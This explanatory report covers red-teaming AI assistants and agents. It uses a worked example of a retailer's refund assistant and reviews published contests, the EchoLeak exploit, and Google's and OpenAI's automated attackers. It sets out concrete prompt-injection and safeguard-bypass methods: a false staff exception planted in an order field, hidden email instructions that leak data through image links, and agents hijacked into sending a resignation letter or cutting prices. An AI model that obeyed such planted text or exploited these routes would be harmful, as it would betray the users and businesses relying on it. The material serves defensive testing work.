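Microsoft automates much of its red teaming with PyRIT, its own open-source tool, but still relies on people to choose which risks to test, judge answers in specialised fields such as medicine, and recognise harms that depend on culture. Bullwinkel and colleagues also conclude that red teaming is never finished. A company should assume that a model given untrusted text could produce any output, including private information from its input. Repeated rounds of attack and repair can only make an attack more expensive, ideally too expensive to be worth carrying out.

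The paper is Microsoft's account of its own products, and Microsoft staff chose its five cases. It doesn't say how many faults the red team found or what share Microsoft repaired, and repairs are the job of the product teams, not the red team. So the paper is good evidence of how such products fail and a useful guide to running a red-teaming exercise, but it can't show how much safer the exercises made the products.

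### Two weeks attacking the refund assistant

The retailer gives three testers a copy of the assistant with invented customers and orders, connected to a payment service that moves no real money. One tester comes from the security team, one from customer service and one from an outside firm.

Harm here means that the payment service pays out money that the returns policy doesn't allow. The team writes down 30 such cases, including a refund for a worn-out kettle and a second refund for the same returned lamp.

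The imagined attacker is a customer who can open several accounts, write to the assistant, upload photographs and fill in any field on the order form. The attacker can't read the assistant's instructions or log in as staff. The testers record these assumptions because changing them would change the results.

**Attack classes.** The testers agree to try at least:

- false claims, such as a colleague's approval
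- pressure over a long conversation
- forbidden requests in disguise, for example as a game or in another language
- text planted in photographs or order fields
- actions in an unexpected order or at the same moment

Only the last of these would be familiar to most software testers, and it needs no persuasion at all.

For scoring, an attempt is one conversation of up to 15 messages. It succeeds if the test payment service records a forbidden refund. If the model promises a refund but the service never records one, the promise goes on a separate list. This rule is strict, but it avoids arguments about whether a reply was "bad".

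Suppose the team makes 20 attempts at each of the 30 cases, and 24 of the 600 attempts succeed, all because of two faults.

In 19 attempts, the attacker used the gift-message field to claim that staff had agreed to an exception. The assistant read the message as part of the order, and the model passed the "exception" to the eligibility check, which accepted it. In the other five, the attacker returned an item and asked for the refund in two conversations at once. Both requests passed the eligibility check before the payment service had recorded either refund, so the service paid twice.

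The double refund, which succeeded five times, is a more serious fault than the gift-message trick. The trick produces refunds before the goods come back, so the daily cap should limit the loss to €4,000. The double refund happens after the warehouse has scanned the parcel, when the cap no longer applies, so someone who returns 100 items worth €200 each could collect an extra €20,000.

**Repair.** Instructing the model to ignore gift messages would probably stop some attempts. It is safer to keep the messages out of the model's input, since the assistant doesn't need them, and to have the eligibility check look up exceptions in the staff system. To prevent the double refund, the payment service locks an order while it processes a payment.

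After the repairs, the testers repeat every successful attack several times, because the model's output varies. If an attack used to work half the time, one failure shows very little, but five failures in a row would happen only about 3% of the time if the repair had no effect. The testers then try to get round the repairs, for instance by moving the false exception to the delivery instructions. Finally, they send 200 legitimate requests to check that the repairs don't harm honest customers by blocking them.

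### What an attack success rate depends on

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach a stated goal. Here, 24 of 600 attempts succeeded, a rate of 4%. The retailer could also report the share of goals that testers reached within 20 attempts each, which is 20%, because they obtained six of the 30 forbidden refunds.

Published research sometimes mixes up such figures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method had 392 attempts at each request, while the second method's score counted only one answer. The researchers also sent each of a set of harmful requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B, an older model, changing only a setting to make its answers more random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best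 of 17 attack methods reached 88% on the same model, though a different judge scored the answers.

Red-teaming results also depend on the attacker's skill. *AgentXploit* (2026) compares three attackers on the same 629 test cases. Ready-made attacks succeeded in 41.5% of cases and an older automated attacker in 52.7%. A newer one, which could revise its attack up to 50 times, succeeded in 79.2%.

The meaning of a red-teaming result also depends on which requests the testers choose as goals. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that one study had counted as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity, and found only one clear violation. Answering the other nine may not be a failure.

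Uneven scoring errors can distort a comparison, as with the judge that graded two models' biology answers. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true vulnerability rate of 50%, but a judge that is 80% accurate on both gives a rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on how often the model replies. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if four of five judge models agree. An automated attack that keeps refining its most promising attempts succeeded on 8.5% of goals against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. But Fable 5 replied to only 56.1% of the attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus. Among the prompts that each model answered, the rates were nearly equal, at 10.1% and 9.7%. Which figure is better depends on the question, because an attacker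 gains nothing when a model doesn't reply, but a model that often doesn't reply is of little use to legitimate users.

### One hundred attempts at 1%

A low rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, that is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. At 392 attempts it is 98%.

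Real attackers try to use what they learn from one attempt to improve the next, so their attempts may not be independent. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revises its attacks after each round. In tests on customer-management software, it succeeded about 37% of the time in the first round and over 85% within three rounds. Three independent attempts, each with a 37% chance of success, would have succeeded at least once about 75% of the time.

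The formula can also exaggerate the danger. Suppose the 1% is an average over 100 goals, and the attacker always reaches one of them and never reaches the other 99. Repeated attempts would still reach only that one goal. Real systems fall between this case and the one the formula assumes. In the experiments on Llama 2, making the model's output more random left the average success rate of a single attempt at about 20% over most settings, but increased the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

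The defender can also stop the attempts from being independent. If the retailer refers an account to staff after five refused requests, a thief needs 20 accounts to make 100 attempts. This limit may help more than a modest improvement in the model if opening an account takes some effort.

### Two competitions in attacking agents

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their rules. The security company Gray Swan hosted the contest, and its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. The organisers built 44 scenarios with simulated tools and ran them on 22 models whose names they hid. In one scenario, the attacker tried to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. Automated judges scored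 the entries, and human experts handled appeals.

The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. The official rate is 12.7% because the organisers divided by user sessions, which could presumably contain several attempts. Attacks typed into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1%. This is a reason for the retailer to spend at least as much time on order fields and documents as on what customers type.

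A second contest dealt only with hidden instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attempt succeeded if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, gave the user a reply with no sign of it. The attackers succeeded 8,648 times. Their success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. These are 2025 models, and the leading developers have since released stronger ones.

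Attacks that beat Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44–81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus. The retailer would therefore learn little about a strong model by trying its attacks on a cheap, weak one.

Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts until the contest closed, so the participants had not run out of attacks. But many of the successful attacks were near copies. One person contributed 63 almost identical attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A company that reported these as 63 findings would have found only one technique. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a bigger collection may hide repeats of the same attack.

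*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that contests are needed because fixed tests don't change as attackers adapt. Kahn's (2026) *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* reports that Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes.

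### Why 4% of attacks isn't 4% of conversations

The exercise's 4% rate can't be applied to the assistant's 200,000 monthly conversations, because all 600 test conversations were attacks and nearly all customers are honest. Doing so would predict 8,000 wrongful refunds a month, 32 times the retailer's budget.

The number of wrongful refunds depends on how many attacks there are and how often they work. If thieves start 100 conversations a month and succeed as often as the testers did, 4% of the time, they will get four wrongful refunds. But thieves choose and share the methods that work best. If they try a trick 500 times and it works 80% of the time, they will get 400. The red team can't predict the number of attacks or their success rate, because it doesn't know how many thieves there are or which methods they will share.

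Dziemian and colleagues similarly call the success rates in their contest an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks happen, because participants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A thief at the retailer's shop would know less, but could reply to the assistant and try again, which the contest didn't allow.

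The retailer still needs its random sample of refunds to measure ordinary mistakes. If no customer has used the gift-message trick yet, a low error rate in that sample is not evidence that the system can resist it.

### EchoLeak and the parts around the model

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found that an outsider who couldn't log in to Microsoft 365 Copilot could steal confidential data from it by sending an employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak. The attack worked when the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email along with internal material. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

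Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how the attack passed each safeguard:

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A filter for planted instructions | The email read like a message to the employee and never mentioned AI |
| Removal of outside links from Copilot's answers | The software missed some ways of writing a link |
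| The user's decision whether to click | Browsers load images without a click, so the attacker used an image |
| A browser rule that allowed images only from approved addresses | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch content from other addresses |

The stolen data travelled as part of the image's address.

Testing the model alone could have shown that it followed instructions in an email, but not whether data could leave the company, because that depended on the link filter, browser and Teams service. Testing each part separately might also have missed the problem, since a service that fetches web content seems harmless until somebody combines it with the other parts.

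Several safeguards in a row are also weaker than they look if an attacker can test each one separately. Suppose each of four safeguards stops nine attempts in ten. An attacker who sees only the final result needs about 10,000 attempts on average, but one who can test each safeguard separately needs about 40. Aim's researchers worked in stages like this. The earliest version of their attack needed a click, and a later one needed the employee to accept an invitation to a website. They then found a route that needed neither.

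Microsoft's own red team knew about this kind of attack, but knowing that a type of attack exists is much easier than finding every place where it works. In the team's account, published in the same month that Aim found EchoLeak, Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a scammer who emails hidden instructions to an assistant that summarises messages.

Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) dates Microsoft's full repair to May 2025 and the public disclosure to 11 June. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and found no sign that anyone had used it against customers. Official severity ratings differ. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the flaw as 9.3 out of 10, or "critical", while the US vulnerability database rates it 7.5, or "high", according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The retailer should therefore rank its findings by what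 an attacker could do to its customers and money, and treat a published score as a rough guide.

The refund assistant's testers should also attack it through the real chat window. If that window loads images from any address, a planted instruction could make the assistant leak a customer's order history through an image link, even though the assistant has no tool for sending messages.

### From "no serious finding" to "safe"

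Suppose the next exercise finds nothing serious, and a manager concludes that the assistant is safe. That conclusion needs all of these premises:

1. The testers tried the kinds of attack that thieves will try.
2. They tried as hard as thieves will.
3. They would have noticed a success.
4. Customers use the same system that the testers attacked.
5. A system that resists attack does no other serious harm.

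Testers can cover every class of attack on their list and still miss one that isn't on it. The automated attacker in *AgentXploit* found eight vulnerabilities outside the set its designers were scoring. The retailer's team might never think to test the gift-message field, because it belongs to a different part of the website.

A red team is more likely to find nothing if it makes few attempts or uses known attacks. At the 0.5% attack success rate measured against Opus 4.5, a team that made 200 independent attempts would have a 37% chance of finding nothing. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that attacks based on published techniques failed in all 40 trials against newer models, despite high success rates in the original papers. This shows that the models resist those versions of the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive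 attackers, who adjust their methods to the defence, easily bypassed defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. The 3/*n* bound for a sample without failures doesn't help here, because thieves don't draw their attacks at random from the testers' list. A thief can also automate the work, as OpenAI does with the attacking model in *GPT-Red* (2026).

The retailer can check its testers' effort by planting five known faults in the test copy. If the testers find only two, their failure to find any other faults is weak evidence that there are none. Finding all five is encouraging, though the retailer would probably have the most trouble inventing the kinds of faults that are hardest to find.

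The second competition rewarded attacks that left no trace in the agent's reply, and thousands succeeded. A tester who reads only replies would miss them, so the retailer scores attacks by checking payments. Scoring can also count failed attacks as successes. In the tests on newer models, both apparent successes in multi-step tasks were errors caused by a change in a bank balance during the experiment.

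Red-teaming results apply to the system that was tested, which may differ from the live one. A new order field or a replacement model can introduce a fault after the exercise ends. The test copy may also lack something the live system has, such as a browser that loads images.

The exercise on forbidden refunds didn't test whether the assistant refuses honest customers or gives dangerous advice about a battery. The assistant could do either even if it blocked every attempt to get a forbidden refund.

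The manager can truthfully say that three people with a customer's access spent two weeks attacking version 3.4 and found no way to obtain the 30 forbidden refunds. This should make the retailer somewhat more confident, particularly if the same people found serious faults last time, but it isn't enough to justify raising the €2,000 cap.

### What a finding is worth

Those premises don't matter when the testers find a failure. One repeatable double refund proves that the payment service can pay twice, even if the testers missed other failures. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof", and their criticism of success rates mostly doesn't apply to it.

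Such proof can easily save more than it costs. At €500 a day per tester, the two-week exercise costs €15,000 for three people over ten working days. The double refund alone could have cost the retailer €20,000 before anyone noticed. EchoLeak would have been worth far more to a criminal, and Microsoft could fix it in time because researchers had looked for it first.

Red teaming also makes theft take more effort. If the easy tricks no longer work and a thief needs 40 hours to find a new one, a €200 refund earns them only €5 an hour. They can earn more by repeating or selling the trick, so the retailer also needs refund caps and quick detection. It should fix the cause of each fault rather than block the tester's exact words, because a thief could reword the trick and use it again.

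The retailer can still use success rates to compare two versions of its assistant. The same testers have to attack both, with the same goals, number of attempts and scoring rule, and preferably without knowing which is which. If forbidden refunds fall from 24 to 3 in 600 attempts, the new version is very probably more resistant to those kinds of attack.

Feffer and Sinha warn that treating red teaming as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater". A company can make the test easy to pass by hiring inexperienced testers and excluding the payment service, then announce that the assistant withstood 10,000 attacks. The board learns almost nothing from that number and should ask what the testers were allowed to access, which faults they found, and whether the attacks still work after the repairs.

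## How red teaming is made continuous

The red team's results apply to version 3.4 of the refund assistant. Within weeks, somebody will edit its instructions or connect a new tool, and customers will be using a version that the red team hasn't tested. Repeating the €15,000 exercise after every change would cost too much, so the retailer needs a cheaper test that it can run often and a rule for when to repeat the full exercise.

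### What starts another round

Red teaming is continuous when agreed events start another round of it, without anybody having to argue for one.

| Event | Example | What the retailer runs |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The provider replaces the model | All stored attacks, then two days of new ones |
| Changed instructions | Somebody adds a sentence about politeness | All stored attacks |
| New tool or data source | The assistant can now issue vouchers | All stored attacks, plus new ones aimed at vouchers |
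| Published attack | Researchers describe a way to hide text in photographs | The same attack, adapted to the shop |
| Incident | A thief obtains refunds | The thief's method and variants of it |
| Date | Six months have passed | A full exercise with human testers |

Software can detect some of these events. The retailer already records a hash of the instructions, so a change in the hash can trigger a run of the stored attacks before the new text reaches customers. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research institute RAND, recommends reviewing every change to training data, model code and configuration, and assessing security regularly after deployment. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it retested the model for prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its rules.

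Teams also repeat red teaming on a set date because the other triggers depend on someone noticing a model change or a new attack. A provider can change a model without telling its customers, and most attackers don't publish their methods.

### From a finding to a test case

The retailer should keep every attack that worked as a test case, because the same fault can come back. Each test case contains the starting data, the messages to send and the payment that must not happen. For the double refund, the test case has an invented customer with a returned lamp, two conversations at once, and a check that the payment service records only one refund. Software can run these tests without a person. Engineers call such a collection a regression suite.

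Test cases also come from live conversations, such as the one in which a man received a refund for somebody else's drill. Staff should rewrite these conversations with invented names, because people copy test cases freely and the retailer has promised to delete most conversation text within 90 days.

The suite also needs legitimate requests, because an assistant that refuses everybody would resist every attack. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on successful prompt injections. One common training method cut the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 40% to about 16%. Somebody has to review the expected results whenever the returns policy changes, or the suite will mark correct answers as failures.

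Google runs a cycle like this for Gemini, its AI model, in products such as Gmail and Docs. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a single catalogue of attacks collected from human testers, automated attackers, paid outside researchers and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check for duplicates, label the technique and the harm, and assign an owner. Software then generates variants of the attack. To test a new defence, Google runs the same attacks with and without it, so it can attribute any fall in successful attacks to that defence. Gavish gives no success rates, so the account doesn't show how well the process protects users.

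The retailer could follow the same steps with a spreadsheet and a part-time engineer. After each repair, it retests as it did in the two-week exercise, and then its testers resume looking for new attacks.

### Three successes become twelve

Suppose the suite has grown to 300 attacks, and the provider offers a new model version. Three attacks succeed against the current version and 12 against the new one. The totals leave out which attacks they were, so staff compare the results case by case:

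| | Succeeds on new version | Fails on new version |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded on old version | 3 | 0 |
| Failed on old version | 9 | 288 |

Only the nine cases that changed help to show which version is weaker. If the two versions were equally resistant, a changed case would be as likely to change in one direction as the other, like a coin toss. The chance that all nine go the same way is:

2 × 0.5^9 = 0.004

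This is the two-sided sign test. The 2 is there because nine changes for the better would have been just as surprising.

Comparing only the totals, as though they came from two separate samples, gives weaker evidence (p is about 0.02) and could hide which attacks changed. If the three old attacks had stopped working and 12 others had started working, the totals would be the same, but the sign test would give p = 0.035 and engineers would have 12 new faults to look at.

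Random variation in the model's output doesn't invalidate the test, because it affects both versions, but near-duplicate attacks do. If the nine attacks were rewordings of one trick, they would provide closer to one independent result than nine, so staff have to read them. Suppose that in six, the customer admits dropping the item and then argues until the model records it as faulty. In the other three, the customer sends a photograph of somebody else's broken kettle. Staff run each attack 20 times on both versions, and it usually works on the new one and never on the old one.

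The retailer shouldn't ship this update, because any new repeatable forbidden refund should block a release, regardless of the p-value. If five attacks newly succeeded and none newly failed, the sign test would give p = 0.06, and with only one new success it would give p = 1. A retailer that blocked only statistically significant changes could therefore release all five, even though each could be a repeatable way to take money. The sign test is more useful for milder faults, such as clumsy replies, where a few more may not matter.

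The retailer can keep the old version for refunds and use the new one to answer questions about products. Meanwhile, it can change the software so that a person checks any claim of a fault made after the customer has given a different explanation. If the provider is about to withdraw the old version, the retailer may have to use the new one for refunds too, with a lower refund limit until the software change is ready.

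### Google's old attacks and new ones

If the new version had resisted all 300 attacks, the retailer would know that its old repairs still worked, but much less about how the new version would handle attacks written for it.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated system that attacks past, current and future versions of Gemini. Google DeepMind (2025) says it built the system partly because searching for attacks by hand is slow and models change quickly.

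In the published tests, a simulated user asks the assistant to summarise an email or calendar invitation that contains instructions planted by an attacker. The attack succeeds if the assistant passes on private information, such as the user's passport number, in a form the attacker can read. Google searched for effective instructions in several ways. In one, a model proposes a text and a second model suggests improvements, based on how close the target came to following the instructions. Another adds random characters and keeps those that help. A third, called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), writes several versions of a text, drops the weakest and writes new variations of the rest. A highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to find.

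Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks of this kind. When it reran a large stored set of attacks written against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. But a new TAP search against Gemini 2.5 found a calendar text that worked 94.6% of the time, compared with 100% on the older model.

Those figures aren't directly comparable, because the stored set covered several tools and the 94.6% comes from the worst published combination of method and scenario. In the email scenario, TAP's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6%, and the random-character method stopped working on the calendar. The training helped, but less than the rerun suggested. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that without the new search they would have overestimated the model's resistance.

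The tests left out the other safeguards in Google's products. Adding just one, a warning after the untrusted text that the model must not reveal private information, cut the 94.6% to 6.2%. A retailer can't retrain a rented model, but it can add a warning and have software enforce the most important limits.

### OpenAI's trained attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar programme for Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI trained a model to attack the agent using reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that succeed. Before settling on an attack, the model sends a draft to a simulator, which returns the full reasoning and actions the agent would produce in response. The model then revises the draft and tries again. Seeing the agent's full reasoning gives the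 model an advantage over outside attackers, who don't have access to it.

In one attack it found, an email in the user's inbox contained hidden instructions. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the chief executive a resignation letter. Some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI retrained the agent on such attacks and strengthened its safeguards. It also feeds techniques it sees real attackers using into the same process. But OpenAI published no success rates for the browser, so outsiders can't tell how much the December 2025 update helped.

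In July 2026, OpenAI published results for a later automated attacker, GPT-Red. OpenAI tested it against an older model, GPT-5.1, using scenarios from the hidden-instruction contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. According to OpenAI's summary of *GPT-Red*, the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans.

The results for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained against GPT-Red, show the same difference between old and new attacks as Google's results. None of the contest's human-written attacks worked on it, though the grader mistakenly counted one as a success. *GPT-Red* reports that just under 4% of attempts succeeded when GPT-Red searched for new attacks. The test left out the other safeguards in OpenAI's products, which should lower that figure.

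OpenAI also ran an automatic search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, meaning wordings that work on many forbidden requests. The search used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, of computing on a single standard AI chip. OpenAI committed to continuing automated red teaming while the model is in use.

The retailer can't afford anything like this, but it may not need it. In the contest scenarios, GPT-5.5 with no special training roughly matched the human attackers when it wrote a single attack, and it did better when it could try its attacks on the target first. A rented model connected to a test copy of the refund assistant could therefore be a useful attacker, if the provider's terms allow it.

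### Many copies of one attack

Automated attackers tend to repeat themselves, because an attacker rewarded for every success gains little from finding a second method once the first one works.

He et al. compared two published attack programs on the same small model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith found 7,132 successful attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. They retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against three kinds of attack that neither had seen. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the other copy in 27.5%. The larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons.

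As Zorz points out, the test had only 40 tasks, so the gap was 19 hijacked tasks against 11. If these are treated as two separate samples, the z-score is about 1.8, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The other comparisons differed by only one or two tasks. This is weak evidence that a larger collection makes a defence worse, but it suggests that the number of successful attacks is a poor guide to their value.

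The evidence that the attackers repeat themselves is stronger. He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack worked, grouped the descriptions into techniques, and measured how well those techniques explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. For both programs, the score soon stopped rising, even as more successful attacks were added. Both programs were rewarded for variety, but the rewards were based on differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could earn them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. OpenAI had the same problem when it trained an attacker against a single defending model.

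OpenAI's remedy was to train against many defenders with different weaknesses. He et al. instead gave successful attacks an extra reward for using a new technique. After three models were trained on the results, attacks on them succeeded in at most 10% of the same 40 tasks, even when attackers could revise each attempt about 250 times. The training method was also new, so the variety of attacks may explain only part of this result.

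The retailer's simplest remedy is to count causes instead of successful attacks. Human testers are still worth paying because they can question the task itself. An automated attacker that is allowed to edit only the chat message will never try the gift-message field. OpenAI acknowledges that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider, and it continues to use human and outside testers.

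### Cases the engineers can't read

A team that sees the same 300 attacks every week will learn to pass them, even if nobody cheats. For example, an engineer sees that case 212 fails and adds a sentence to the model's instructions to handle it. The score improves, but a slightly different attack still works.

The usual defence is to hold some cases back from training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept all programming tasks out of this training. On these and other held-out tests, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, but it scored above 97% on several established benchmarks. The held-out attacks were deliberately harder, which probably explains part of the gap, but the benchmark scores alone would have made the model look much more resistant to attack.

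The retailer could let engineers read 200 of its test cases and keep 100 with someone outside the team, who runs them before each release. All versions of a trick should go in the same group, because if the hidden cases are rewordings of the open ones, a narrow fix may pass both.

Suppose that over six months the attack success rate falls from 10% to 1% on the open cases, but only from 9% to 8% on the hidden ones. The engineers have fixed the open examples but left most of the underlying weakness. If they need to see a hidden case to fix it, it moves to the open group and a new hidden case replaces it.

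### Attacking the live system

Red teams have a reason to attack the live system, because a test copy can differ from what customers use. However, a successful attack on the live system can cause real harm.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised in a simulation and then sent its attack to the real agent. The attack made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order another worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the faults, and new safeguards were being tested in July. A similar attack at the retailer could cancel another customer's order for a washing machine.

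Nearly all testing should therefore stay on an isolated copy, as in the two-week exercise. The attacking model has to be isolated as well. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's false police tip both began as internal tests that reached the outside world.

A few live tests are still worth running, to check for differences such as a chat window that loads images. The testers can use the retailer's own accounts and orders, with a total refund limit of perhaps €100 that the payment service enforces. The person on duty should know when the test runs and be able to stop it. Test conversations need a label in the logs, or the attacks will distort the error rate and perhaps trigger the automatic pause on early refunds. The model and its filters mustn't receive the label, since they might then respond differently than they would to a real attack.

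### Repair deadlines

Automation makes faults easier to find, but the retailer still has the same number of engineers to repair them. If testing confirms ten new faults a month and the team repairs six, 48 will be open after a year. Each entry on the list of open faults describes a way to steal from the shop, so access to the list needs to be as tight as access to customers' conversations.

Grouping attacks by cause shortens the list. For the rest, the retailer sets deadlines by severity, starting on the day somebody first reports the fault:

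| Severity | Example | On the first day | Repair within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical: uncapped loss or exposed personal data | Double refund | Withdraw the permission | 3 days |
| High: loss within a cap | Dropped item recorded as faulty, with an early refund | Lower the cap | 14 days |
| Medium: misleading or unfair replies | Promise of a credit that no tool can issue | Tell service staff what to look for | 60 days |
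| Low: no direct harm | Assistant reveals its tone instructions | Nothing | 180 days |

The first-day measure matters most because it reduces the possible loss before anyone understands the fault. Google similarly keeps some of its defences as simple settings so that staff can block a new attack faster than they could retrain a model.

The urgency of a repair depends partly on how much it costs to wait. Lowering the early-refund cap from €2,000 a day to €500 cuts the largest loss from €4,000 to €1,000, but the lower cap covers only about 12 of the usual 30 early refunds a day. The other 18 customers wait for staff, which costs the retailer €2 each, or about €500 over two weeks. That is reasonable for a short delay, but putting off the repair for six months would cost more than €6,000.

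If the deadline for fixing a critical or high-severity fault passes, the payment service should automatically switch off the affected type of refund. The assistant's owner can extend the deadline only in writing, stating the new date and the most the retailer could lose before then. The board should see the age of the oldest serious fault as well as the number still open, because a team can keep that number low by fixing easy faults and putting off the double refund.

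## Who is responsible and what organisations do in practice

The retailer can set repair deadlines for its own engineers, but not for other companies'. If a fault is in the rented model, staff can only report it, limit the damage and wait.

### Who can see and change what

Suppose the retailer also rents its chat window from another firm, an application supplier. At least five parties then have a part in every refund conversation:

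| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text sent to the model, its own servers and model versions | The model, its default settings and its routing |
| Cloud host | Load, outages and network traffic | Machines and network |
| Application supplier | Messages typed into the chat window, and what the window loads | The window's code |
| Deployer (the retailer) | Orders, payments, traces and instructions | Instructions, tools, limits and permissions |
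| User (the customer) | Their own conversation and bank account | Only what they type |

The provider doesn't know the returns policy, so it can't tell whether €45 was the right refund for the headphones. Only the customer knows that the headphones were already broken when she opened the box. Rao and colleagues cite earlier research showing that model developers don't know how people use their models unless deployers monitor that use and report it to them.

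Participants in the NIST workshops asked who should do the monitoring and who should repair what it finds, and the NIST report leaves both questions open. The retailer can answer them for its own system by assigning each task to one party:

| Task | Responsible | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Log tool calls and refunds | Retailer's engineers | The trace ends where a request enters the provider's servers |
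| Log which server and model version replied | Model provider | The retailer can't read this log |
| Log access to the machines | Cloud host | The host can't tell a good answer from a bad one |
| Log what the chat window loads | Application supplier | The retailer knows only what reply it sent |
| Check a monthly sample of refunds | Retailer's service staff | A wrong refund may not reveal whose fault it was |
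| Test daily for silent model changes | Retailer's engineers | The test can't show what changed |
| Test a model before its release | Model provider | The provider lacks the retailer's policies and tools |
| Attack the assistant | Retailer's security lead | Testers need permission to attack suppliers' systems |
| Stop refunds | Head of customer service | The assistant can still give bad advice |
| Withdraw a faulty model | Model provider | The retailer can only switch models or turn the assistant off |

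Customers have no task in this table, because they never agreed to test the assistant.

The hardest faults involve several parties. Microsoft could repair EchoLeak on its own servers, but if a similar leak at the retailer involved the model, the chat window and the retailer's filter, each firm could truthfully say that its part worked as designed. The retailer should therefore lead any joint investigation, and its software should send the conversation identifier to every supplier so that the firms can match their records.

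### What to put in the contract

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, published a draft contract clause on language models in June 2026. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, set out when a supplier would have to notify the government:

| Event | Notice |
|---|---|
| Planned material change, such as a new model | 30 days before |
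| Withdrawal of a model | 30 days before, with a period of access to its successor |
| Change that weakens safeguards, increases bias or worsens performance | Within 7 days of identifying it |
| Emergency change | Immediately |
| Known breach of the clause by any firm in the supply chain | Within 72 hours |

Each notice would have to describe any negative effects and how to reverse the change. The duties would also pass down to the model's developer and to the firms that operate, integrate or support the system. GSA published the text for comment before deciding on further action, so it shows what a large buyer wants but is not a settled rule.

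Thirty days would give the retailer time to run its stored attacks on the new model, spend two days on new attacks and measure its judge model's errors again. Measuring those errors involves checking 600 replies, which takes about 30 hours.

The seven-day notice would help much less. A fault that causes 80 wrong refunds a day would cause 560 in a week, costing €22,400. The seven days also start only when the supplier identifies the change. If Anthropic identified its 2025 routing bug on the day it fixed it, a notice under this clause could have arrived 37 days after the bug began. The retailer should ask for the notice but rely on its own alarms.

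**Access to logs.** Under the GSA draft, a supplier's audit logs would track data processing without capturing the government's data. A similar split would suit the retailer, with the provider logging times, versions and servers and the retailer keeping the text. The contract should let the retailer request the provider's records for a conversation, and should set a deadline for the reply. It should also require suppliers to disclose faults in their own logs, since Microsoft fixed Copilot's audit log without telling customers.

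**Permission to red team.** The draft would let the government run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety without revealing the test data, which makes it harder for a supplier to prepare for the exact questions. But permission to run these tests doesn't clearly include permission to attack the system. The retailer needs written permission that names the systems, the dates and a person to call. Its testers should also use a separate account, because the provider could mistake them for criminals and suspend the account that the live assistant depends on.

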